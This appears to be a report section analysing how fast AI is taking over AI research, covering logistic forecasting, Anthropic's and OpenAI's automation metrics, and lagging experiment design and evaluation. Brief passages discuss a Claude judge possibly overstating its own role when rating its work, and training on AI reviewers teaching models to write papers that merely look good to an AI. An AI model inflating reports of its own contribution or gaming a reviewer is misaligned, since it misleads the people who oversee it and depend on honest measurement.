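More flexible curves don't necessarily forecast better than the simple logistic. Meade and Islam (1995), in *Forecasting with growth curves*, compared 17 models using 25 data series on the spread of telephones in 15 countries. They fitted each model to 20 years of data and tested it on the next 10 or 11. The simple logistic was among the best, along with the Gompertz curve, which grows fastest before the halfway point, and a "local" version of the logistic. All three did significantly better than more elaborate models such as the extended logistic.

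A flexible model has more parameters, and early data may not be enough to estimate them. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added parameters to their models of six innovations, the estimates drifted even more as new data came in.

Choosing the model that best fits past data does not solve the problem, because models that fit about equally well can give different forecasts. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological forecasting*, identified 29 models that researchers had recommended for this kind of forecast. They simulated data from known models and found that measures of fit were not enough to identify which model had produced the data.

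More flexible curves may be worth using when technologies change quickly. Trappey and Wu (2008) compared three models on 22 electronic products. For products with short lives, an extended logistic curve whose ceiling moves over time fitted 70% better than the simple logistic and Gompertz curves. The same kind of model did badly on telephones, which spread over decades. A moving ceiling makes sense if a product's potential market grows as the product improves, but the forecaster then has to predict how the ceiling will move.

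### Solar power, wind power and electric cars

Many of the recent tests of logistic forecasts involve renewable energy. According to Wagenvoort, forecasters have repeatedly underestimated solar power and electric cars, and logistic fits have not reliably fixed the problem. He cites Baumgartner and colleagues, who fitted S-curves to different stretches of the same solar data and got very different forecasts.

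Wagenvoort and his coauthors looked for regularities that could make such forecasts more reliable. They collected 120 historical growth curves and found that technologies typically grow fastest at about 46% of their ceiling, a little earlier than the 50% a logistic curve assumes. A curve with this shape predicted held-back data better than the logistic or Gompertz curve. They then used the historical cases to produce a range of possible futures for each technology instead of a single line. In hindcasts, outcomes fell inside these ranges about as often as they should.

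The ranges are very wide, however. For solar power in 2050, the median forecast is about 80 petawatt-hours a year (a petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours), roughly as much useful energy as the world consumes today, but the 90% range runs from 13 to 470, a factor of 36. For wind power, the range is 4 to 17 petawatt-hours, a factor of about four.

Forecasts for 2030 will be easier to check. Wagenvoort projects, using his correction for low ceilings, that solar capacity will rise from 1,852 gigawatts in 2024 to about 9,000, and that electric cars will go from about 20% of new sales worldwide to about 70%. The car forecast is closer to the kind a lab would need, because it concerns the share of one product as it replaces another. It implies a takeover time of about 12 years. Norway went faster, from 22% of new sales in 2015 to 80% in 2021, but it had strong government support. Wagenvoort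 presents both projections as illustrations of his method, not definitive forecasts. The car projection uses only 15 yearly data points, and both sets of data are several times noisier than the simulated data on which the correction worked well.

### The missing failures

Nearly all of this evidence comes from technologies that succeeded. Wagenvoort's collection of 120 growth curves included only technologies with a complete S-curve, and he removed periods of decline and some outliers. These choices are sensible for studying the shape of growth, but they mean that his forecast ranges are calibrated on technologies that reached a ceiling, and a forecaster cannot know in advance whether a new technology will.

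Failures are easy to miss because a technology that disappears early leaves little data. In *Technological Shift*, Robinson (1979) considers a product that at first costs ten times as much as its established competitor. Such a product may never sell enough for anyone to publish statistics about its market share.

Suppose 100 technologies each reach 5% of their markets, then 60 go on to replace the old technology and 40 stall. A researcher who later collects completed substitutions will find only the 60, all of which kept growing after 5%. From these cases, the researcher might be able to estimate well how quickly successful substitutions happen, but could not tell that a technology at 5% has a 60% chance of success.

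Collections of finished substitutions also underrepresent slow ones. If two technologies started in 2000, one with a takeover time of 10 years and the other with one of 60, only the first could be in such a collection today. A forecaster who used a typical takeover time from the collection would therefore tend to overestimate the speed of a new substitution. Low estimates of the ceiling err in the opposite direction, so the two errors could partly offset each other.

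Fisher and Pry claimed that a substitution will run to completion once it has a few percent of the market. Testing this requires evidence about technologies that reached that share and then stopped gaining, such as nuclear power and plastic in cars. These two were useful tests because the researchers chose them before knowing how they would turn out.

### Forecasts at 5%, 25% and beyond 50%

When a new technology has less than 10% of the market, a logistic forecast depends heavily on assumptions from outside the data. Even if the ceiling is known to be 100%, a modest error in the slope changes the forecast a lot. Suppose the share is 5% and the estimated slope is 0.5 per year. At that slope, the technology would reach half the market in 5.9 years. If the true slope is 0.4, it will take 7.4 years. An unknown ceiling adds to the uncertainty.

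The successful early forecasts were made under favorable conditions. Omicron was certain to keep competing with the older variant for the same hosts, and its advantage stayed fairly steady over the short forecast period. The world energy hindcast from 1920 started when gas had a 2% share, but coal, oil and wood already had long histories. Neither case closely resembles forecasting a single new technology whose advantage and ceiling are both uncertain.

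At a 25% share, the timing is easier to forecast if the ceiling is known. With the same two slopes, the technology would reach half the market in 2.2 or 2.7 years, a difference of about six months. But the forecaster does not know the ceiling, so a 25% share does not guarantee a reliable estimate. If the ceiling is 100%, the substitution is a quarter complete, and Wagenvoort's simulations suggest that a fit will probably still put the ceiling too low. If it is 50%, the substitution is half complete, and the data contain much more information about the ceiling.

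Forecasts improve once a substitution is past its midpoint, but large errors remain possible. Parvin, Beruvides and Tercero-Gómez (2022) tested this in *In Situ Technological Innovation Diffusion Rate Accuracy Assessment*. They took 42 innovations that had spread through the United States, from the telephone to the tablet computer, and estimated how fast each was spreading by applying the logistic and Bass models to only part of its history.

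| Part of the life cycle seen | Median error in the two models | Standard deviation of the errors | Largest overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% and 14% | 52% and 64% | 286% |
| 70% | −1% and 4% | 17% and 20% | 61% |
| 90% | −2% and −1% | 5% and 5% | 9% |

Halfway through the life cycle, the typical error was small, but the estimated speed for at least one innovation was almost four times the true speed. Estimates improved most between 60% and 70% of the life cycle. Because all 42 innovations succeeded, these results exclude the risk that a technology might stall or reverse, as margarine did.

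*Beyond S-curves* (2022), a paper on forecasting with neural networks, points out that an S-curve fit becomes more certain but less useful as data accumulate, because most of the development has already happened. Automation of research may be a partial exception, because under Amdahl's law automating the last few percent of the work makes a large difference to output. But even with half the curve visible, the 20% error in the simulations that Modis reported is too large to tell a ceiling of 90% from one of 99%.

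## How much of the work in AI labs does AI do now?

The ideal data for a substitution curve would be AI's share of a fixed set of research tasks, measured the same way every few months for several years. No lab has published such data. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much code AI writes, how long AI agents run and what they cost. An estimate of how much of Anthropic's research work AI leads also came out in September 2026.

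### AI-written code at Anthropic

Until February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic's engineers merged (added to the company's shared codebase). That month, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude's share was over 80% by May 2026. In a securities filing that October, the company said Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

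The last two figures may not measure the same thing, though the series looks like an S-curve nearing its ceiling. The May figure, over 80%, covers only lines of code merged to production, meaning code in live use. Shortly before, Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated that Claude wrote 90% or more of the company's code, but that estimate included scripts and experimental code. The September figure could therefore reflect real growth since May, a broader definition, or both.

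A change in definition could look like a lot of substitution in a logistic fit, because the logit scale magnifies differences between shares near 0% or 100%. Going from 80% to 90% raises the logit by 0.81, about as much as going from 31% to 50%.

Anthropic considers the May figure conservative. The system that attributes lines to Claude misses some of them, and the lines not attributed to Claude include code that ordinary software generated automatically. Suppose that of every 100 merged lines, Claude wrote 80, people wrote 12 and other software generated 8. Claude wrote 80% of all the lines, but 87% of those written by either Claude or a person. The second percentage better measures how far AI has replaced people.

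Lines of code are also a poor unit of work. Redwood Research argued in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code with very little value. The share also depends on which repositories a lab counts. A lab that keeps its throwaway experiments in the main codebase will report a different share from one that keeps them elsewhere, even if their engineers work the same way.

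A high AI share does not show that people write less code than before. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all handwritten, and now merges 800, matching the eightfold rise at Anthropic. If Claude writes 80% of the 800, some of the other 160 are generated automatically and people write the rest. Claude's true share is probably above 80%, but even at 90%, 80 lines a day would remain, not many fewer than in 2024.

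Many engineers probably write much less code now. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that it had been about five months since they last wrote any. The published share can't show how common this is, because the total amount of code has grown so much.

The figures for Anthropic's code also cover the whole company, not only AI research. Even if they measured perfectly who writes the code, we would learn little from them about who chooses the experiments or interprets the results.

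### How Anthropic's automation index works

Anthropic's index covers much more of the research process. The company sampled staff and drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages and other documents. It sorted the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the narrowest level, according to IT之家. Anthropic then froze the categories so later readings would cover the same kinds of work.

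Claude next investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes. A separate Claude model used this evidence to assign an automation level from AL0 to AL5.

Suppose one category is finding out why training code crashes. If engineers usually give Claude the error message and then approve its fix, the judge should choose AL4, "leads". If they tell Claude where to look, decide which of its ideas to try and put the fix together themselves, the judge should choose AL3, "collaborates".

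In August 2026, Claude was at the "leads" level for about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at "collaborates" or above for over 90%, so at least 64% of the work was at "collaborates" itself. None of the work was fully autonomous.

A forecaster could use the index to argue that the takeover has not started, by counting only fully autonomous work, or that it is nearly over, by also counting collaboration. For a substitution model, "leads" is the most reasonable threshold, because at "collaborates" people still make the decisions. But people still supervise and correct work that AI leads, so a share of 26% does not mean that 26% of human labor has disappeared.

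The rise from under 1% to 26% is also partly a result of using a threshold. A task counts only once it moves from AL3 to AL4, and then it counts in full. If Claude was already doing most of the work on many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved all of them to AL4 within a few months. The share of work that AI leads could then rise much faster than the amount of human labor AI saves.

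How the categories are weighted matters here too. If debugging takes up a tenth of staff time but is only one of 378 narrow categories, counting all categories equally would give it almost no weight.

### How reliable are the ratings?

Anthropic compared the Claude judge's ratings with those of its own staff and found that they matched exactly 59% of the time. Two staff members rating the same work matched only 35% of the time, so people who know the work well evidently disagree about where it falls on the scale.

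This is limited evidence for the judge, because a rater can match staff more often than they match each other just by giving the most common answer. Suppose half of all staff ratings were AL3, a quarter AL4, 15% AL2 and 10% AL1, and that staff agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. Two employees would then match about 35% of the time, while a judge that ignored the evidence and always answered AL3 would match an employee 50% of the time. The real judge matched 59% of the time and used more than one level, so its ratings probably contain some information about the tasks. But most of the gap between 59% and 35% could arise without the judge understanding the work better than staff do.

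The match rate also doesn't show which way the errors go. The errors that matter most for the 26% figure are between AL3 ("collaborates") and AL4 ("leads"). If the judge rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 and never made the opposite mistake, the true AL4 share in August would be about 19%. The February result puts some limit on this error, because a judge that often made it would have rated more than 1% of the work as AL4 then, unless little of the work had reached AL3.

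A bigger problem is that Claude judges its own work. It also gathers the evidence, and if it overstates its role at that stage, it may be unable to detect the error when it judges. Comparing its judgments with those of staff would reveal this bias only if staff did not share it, and they may well share it. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticized the sample size, the wording and the coarseness of the questions, and noted that earlier research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. That survey asked different questions from the index, but it also relied on employees' impressions of how much AI helps them.

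Anthropic could also switch to a newer Claude model as the judge between readings. If that model tends to give higher ratings, the automation share will rise even if the work hasn't changed. To avoid this, the company would need to keep the old judge or use the new one to rate the earlier months again.

The February figure is especially uncertain because the task categories came from work done in July. They would leave out common tasks that disappeared between February and July, including any that AI made unnecessary, and include tasks that nobody was doing in February. If many of the new tasks came from using AI agents, AI probably leads an unusually large share of them, which would make the rise since February look steeper than it was on the older tasks.

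Freezing the categories avoids this problem in future readings, but a list based on how people worked in July 2026 could miss much of what matters later. Epoch AI, whose scale Anthropic adapted, warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all.

Independent raters could settle some of these doubts by watching a sample of tasks from start to finish and recording who made each decision. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them about as much access as its internal risk assessment teams have. Their job will include monitoring metrics such as this index.

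### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

OpenAI measures how long its agents run. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, without a person prompting each step. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than people worked.

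Fortune (2026) included the ratio among "striking details" of how AI was speeding up OpenAI's research. The ratio is based on how long the agents ran, so it doesn't show that AI now does three times as much research as people, or about 76% of the total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 hours of agent time spread over many agents running at once, including subagents that other agents started.

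If a researcher has four agents each spend two hours fixing the same bug and keeps the best fix, that adds a full agent-workday to the total, although a person might have fixed the bug in an hour. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds just as much. A model that does the same work in half the time would halve the number of agent-workdays, so an improvement in AI could look like a decline in automation.

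To turn runtime into an automation share, a forecaster would have to know how much human labor an hour of agent time replaces.

| Human labor replaced by one agent-hour | Labor replaced per eight-hour human workday | Implied automation share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours | 0% |
| 6 minutes | 2.5 hours | 24% |
| 1 hour | 24.8 hours | 76% |
| 5 hours | 124 hours | 94% |

OpenAI's figure is consistent with every row. Even the lower rows could be misleading, because much of what the agents do might be extra work that nobody would otherwise have done. People also spend some of their working day directing the agents. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once.

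OpenAI also defines "researcher" broadly, counting everyone in its research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Its data cover most but not all use of coding agents.

*AI agents are here for real this time* (Axios, 2026) reports a figure from an earlier study of OpenAI's staff that is even easier to misread. Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work, accounted for 99.8% of employees' output tokens, the small chunks of text that models produce. The figure compares Codex with ChatGPT, so it shows that employees had moved almost entirely from a chatbot to agents. It doesn't measure AI's share of the lab's work, because it leaves out the work humans did.

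### Spending and researchers' time

By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using over $600 worth of agent computation a day, at the prices outside customers pay. Researchers in the top tenth by usage each used over $7,000 worth. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites a figure of up to $23,000 a day from a second OpenAI report, published in November. That figure is a maximum, so it can't be compared directly with either August figure to estimate growth.

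If a researcher costs the company $1 million a year, or about $4,000 per working day, the median researcher's daily spending on AI of $600 would equal 15% of their labor cost, and a heavy user's $7,000 would equal 175%. Usage at OpenAI is very uneven, so the average is a poor guide to how a typical researcher works.

The ratio of agent spending to labor cost is not an automation share either. If the price of computation fell by half and researchers used their agents exactly as before, the ratio would fall by half even though AI was doing the same work. The prices outside customers pay may also differ a lot from what the computation costs OpenAI.

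The November installment, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, covers agent use relative to labor costs and where researchers spend their time. Time-use data are closer to what a substitution model needs because they measure human labor directly, but interpreting them requires knowing whether the amount of work changed. Suppose a researcher spent 15 hours a week on debugging in January and 5 hours in August. If the amount of debugging stayed the same, AI has saved ten hours a week. If the researcher now runs three times as many experiments, debugging them by hand would have taken 45 hours, so AI has done the equivalent of 40 hours of work. Only ten of those hours replaced human labor, and the other 30 are extra work.

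Shares of time also have to add up to 100%, so as AI takes over some tasks, people will spend a larger share of their time on the others. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. A researcher whose planning time rises from 20% to 80% of the week might be planning four times as much work, without AI having replaced them at any task.

OpenAI's most direct evidence of replacement is on a much smaller scale. Researchers there now ask other teams for less help when an experiment will not run. Over 2026 they posted fewer and fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions went instead. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting also saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Colleagues say that agents are very good at this kind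 of problem, though more reliable infrastructure could also explain some of the decline.

### Why the figures can't be combined

There is little data, and the series are hard to combine because they differ in what counts as AI's contribution and in what it is compared with.

| Measure | AI's contribution | Compared with | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production code, Anthropic | Lines Claude wrote | All merged lines | Low single digits before February 2025; over 80% in May 2026 |
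| Code contributions, Anthropic | Claude's contributions | All code contributions | Over 90% in September 2026 |
| Automation index, Anthropic | Work Claude leads | All work in the frozen categories | Under 1% in February 2026; about 26% in August |
| Agent runtime, OpenAI | Hours agents run | Hours people work | Less than 1 to 1 before June 2026; 3.1 to 1 in mid-August |
| Codex use, OpenAI | Tokens from Codex | Tokens from Codex and ChatGPT | 99.8%, reported in June 2026 |

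Only the automation index measures AI's share of a defined set of research tasks. But it has only two readings, and any two points fit a straight line, so they can't test whether the logits follow one. The February reading is also given only as "under 1%", which leaves its logit uncertain. On the logit scale, 0.9% and 0.1% are 2.2 apart, about the same distance as 50% and 90%.

OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens into Epoch AI's six phases of research, while Anthropic used Epoch's levels of automation. OpenAI's data therefore show what kinds of work its agents are used for, but not how much of that work they do. Anthropic's headline figure shows how much of the work Claude leads overall, without breaking it down by phase. Outsiders could start to compare the two companies if each published both breakdowns.

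Companies also publish these figures voluntarily. When OpenAI published results for a much simpler measure, the prediction error of models after the first stage of training, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote, "Labs rarely share this kind of data" (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). He then released Anthropic's own results, so one company's disclosure can evidently encourage another's. But a company that can choose what to publish can also stop publishing, change the definition or pick the measure that suits its argument. A high automation share might impress investors or support a case for regulation. OpenAI thinks AI companies should be required to publicly track their progress toward AI that improves itself.

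Outside evaluators can help measure how much AI speeds up a lab's research, but companies still control what they can reveal. METR spent 11 weeks assessing whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it reviewed employee surveys and data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. Readers therefore can't check much of METR's reasoning, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

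### Proposals for better measurements

Researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance, have proposed a set of metrics that companies and independent groups could track with government support. One is the capital share of AI R&D spending, the fraction spent on things like chips rather than on people. If AI replaces researchers, this share should rise. Unlike the automation index, it doesn't require anyone to judge whether AI "led" a task, and accountants could calculate it from existing records. But it would also rise if a lab bought more chips to train larger models while people did the same work as before. The metric would be more useful if labs separated the computation agents use to do research from the computation used for training and experiments.

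GovAI also proposes measuring how researchers allocate their time, which would help show whether people do less work on particular tasks as the capital share rises. Other proposed metrics concern safety rather than substitution, such as the number of incidents in which AI systems subvert their developers' intentions.

Toner and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology propose tracking benchmark scores alongside AI use inside the companies. If scores kept improving while use leveled off, this could be an early sign that the automation share was approaching a ceiling below 100%. The code figures alone could not show this, because coding might be almost completely automated while other research tasks had barely changed.

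To produce a series suitable for fitting a logistic curve, labs would need to agree on a common task list, weight the tasks by the human hours they took at the start, and have the same raters assess them every quarter. Epoch AI designed its list partly to give labs a common vocabulary, and has invited researchers to correct it. If quarterly readings began in late 2026, a forecaster would have five data points by the end of 2027. Much of the substitution could have happened by then if the share of work that AI leads keeps rising as quickly as it did between February and August 2026.

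## Are experiment design and evaluation following coding?

Forecasting AI's takeover of AI research with a single logistic curve assumes that AI takes over coding, experiment design and evaluation on about the same schedule. If it doesn't, its overall share may not follow an S-curve. Suppose coding is half the work and AI takes it over within two years, then takes over the other half three years later. The overall share would climb to 50%, stall, and climb again. A forecaster who fitted a curve during the stall would put the ceiling at about half its true level.

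The researchers and engineers Owen interviewed in 2024 expected coding, experiment design and evaluation to be automated at different rates. They thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and that automation would focus on coding in the near term. They have been broadly right about the order so far, but it is less clear whether automation of the other work will catch up.

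### Coding and experiments with a fixed goal

AI does best at work that a computer can check. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days for a person. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

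Anthropic has its own optimization test, in which each new Claude model gets code that trains a small AI system and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Real training runs would not speed up as much as the test code, because the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

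The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The human times are least certain for long tasks. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the other times (METR, 2026).

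Some doublings are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of task length. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

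Success rates are lower on the tasks that researchers actually give to AI. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had done what researchers asked, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 at several task lengths. But the agents needed a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks, and people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The classifier left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably removed some of the most open-ended work.

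The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% time horizon of very roughly three hours on OpenAI's real work, compared with up to 27 hours for the best models on METR's tasks. The ninefold difference is rough because the two figures come from different models.

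Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated METR horizons for OpenAI's models from their benchmark scores and compared them with the same models' horizons on the company's internal tasks. At a success rate of 80%, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the internal ones. However, researchers may sometimes delegate impossible tasks, an objection Naam also discusses. If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no agent could succeed at 80% of them.

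Success also varies a lot within one company. Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Checking a training run belongs to Epoch AI's *run* phase and writing inference code to its *build* phase, so some routine work in other phases is ahead of the hardest coding.

Anthropic reports faster progress on its most open-ended engineering problems, in which the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Claude succeeded at 76% of them in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Another Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if Claude needed no corrections. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude took about two hours to find the setting responsible and confirm a fix. Although the cause was unknown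 at the start, the fix was easy to verify because the crashes stopped, and much of experiment design lacks such a clear sign of success.

### Choosing what to try

To test research judgment, Anthropic used real sessions from early 2026 in which researchers and Claude had worked on open-ended problems, such as a model's unexplained low score on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction before the session recovered. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the AI's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice.

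Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Because the comparison covers only 129 moments, the margin of error on that 13-point rise is about 12 points, or somewhat less if the two models tended to succeed at the same moments. The improvement is probably real, but it could be anywhere from roughly 1 to 25 points.

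A score of 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, so many sensible alternatives would have won. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If all of a researcher's decisions were like those in one set or the other, about two-thirds would have to be poor for Mythos Preview to win more often than it lost. Claude may also favor suggestions from other Claude models when it acts as the judge, which would inflate both scores but affect the trend less if the bias stayed the same.

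Claude has also designed experiments for a whole project. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find out how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score was 0% if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computation. They came up with every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

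These agents had a score that showed whether each idea worked. Researchers often have to decide for themselves which hypotheses are worth testing and what evidence would settle the question.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI on research with no fixed score. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models take on, and the other how to detect when new data differ from a model's usual data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper, with $3,000 to spend on AI use, plus additional credits for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

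The agents did almost all of the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 coauthors who answered a question about this before the test, 9 expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The graders still firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with ideas similar to the original researchers' first ideas, but abandoned them after small tests, often on handpicked or artificial data, and settled for something less ambitious. In the persona study, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after 5 hours. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software for running the agent, they saw nearly all of the same failures.

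Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. The original authors had spent months on their questions, and no human team tried to answer them in six days. But lack of time or money doesn't explain the failures, because both agents finished early and left more than half of their AI budget unspent, even though Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use it.

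OpenAI's records of agent use also suggest that agents do little high-level planning. When the company sorted its agents' output by type of work, the largest category in January 2026 was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because planning takes few words. An agent might write thousands of lines of code to test an idea and one paragraph recommending that the team drop it. Even if AI made every important decision in a lab, planning could be a small share of its output. OpenAI would learn more by counting decisions and recording who made them.

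### Writing tests, judging results and reviewing code

AI already does some evaluation work routinely but still does other evaluation work badly. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, reported that people at leading labs increasingly use AI to write software tests and check code. These tests have a clear purpose because the programmer knows what the code should do.

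It is harder to design an evaluation from which researchers can learn something useful about a model. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked AI models to do this and its staff considered none of the results useful. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

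AI reviewers can find flaws in research but fail to separate the serious ones from the minor ones. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents could ask AI reviewers for feedback on their drafts. The agents' main reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the flaws that human graders later raised. But it listed the most damaging flaws among many minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. A more lenient outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked as accurate as the main reviewer.

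Models also struggle to judge arguments and evidence. In another of METR's tests, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues on detecting changes in data, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. The grader called this a huge leap. Yet the same agent checked its figures carefully enough to catch a statistical error that had briefly seemed to reverse its main finding. A lab could let such an agent verify the numbers but would still need someone else to interpret them.

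The best evidence that AI can take over code review comes from Anthropic. It examined the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website and found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of them before they reached users. Anthropic's engineers had missed these bugs, so catching a third would have been an improvement. However, the analysis leaves out the bugs that engineers caught. Claude might miss many of those, so the figure does not show that Claude could replace human reviewers. A lab would also need to know how often Claude raises false alarms.

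Human reviewers limit how much a company gains from faster coding, as Anthropic has found, and will do so until AI can replace them. If each developer proposes twice as many changes, reviewers must spend either twice as long on review or half as long on each change. Better code would be easier to review. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026, though not everyone there agrees.

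A company can remove this limit by letting AI approve changes, and it may be tempted to do so before AI is as good as people at reviewing code. A management decision could then raise AI's share of code review from near zero to near 100% in a week, and a logistic curve fitted to earlier data would not predict the jump. A serious incident could also lead the company to bring back human reviewers.

### A delay or a lower ceiling?

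Experiment design and evaluation lag behind coding. They might follow the same curve after a fixed delay, or they might level off at a lower ceiling. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be an ability that models lack at first and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. But it also says that a great researcher's judgment might not come from more computing power and data, in which case further progress would require a new idea.

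Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because none of the abilities it can measure has started to level off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, similarly reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns when it assessed research at Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) This is some evidence against a nearby ceiling, but much weaker evidence against a distant one, which early data can hardly reveal.

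The improvement in AI models' research judgment is better evidence for a delay. Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's comparison of next steps, newer models design better evaluations in METR's test, and Kinniment and colleagues found progress on other hard-to-score tasks. But none of these results measures how much of a lab's design or evaluation work AI does.

The best argument for a lower ceiling is that reinforcement learning, which labs use to train models by rewarding successful attempts, works best when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but warned that other abilities might not have sped up as much. It is much harder to check whether a research question is worth two months of a team's time, and the answer may take months to arrive.

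Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, doubt that improvement on easily checked tasks will lead to explosive progress across AI research. They expect quick gains in areas such as efficiency, where a computer can measure success. But they leave open whether better training could overcome the agents' weaknesses in creativity and judgment, and whether AI progress depends on open-ended research. Anthropic argues that progress mostly doesn't depend on it, because major new ideas arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

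The ceiling for experiment design may therefore depend on evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if an AI reviewer could reliably recognize good research, labs could use its verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning. Design would then become more like coding, and its lag behind coding would probably be temporary. If AI reviewers remain unreliable, training on their verdicts could instead teach models to write papers that look good to an AI.

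For now, a delay seems somewhat more likely than a permanent ceiling far below coding's. Scores have improved on the measures of judgment that researchers have repeated, and Kirgis and colleagues ran their main experiments on Claude Opus 4.8, which already has successors. But there is too little evidence to estimate the length of the delay or to rule out a ceiling of, say, 70%.

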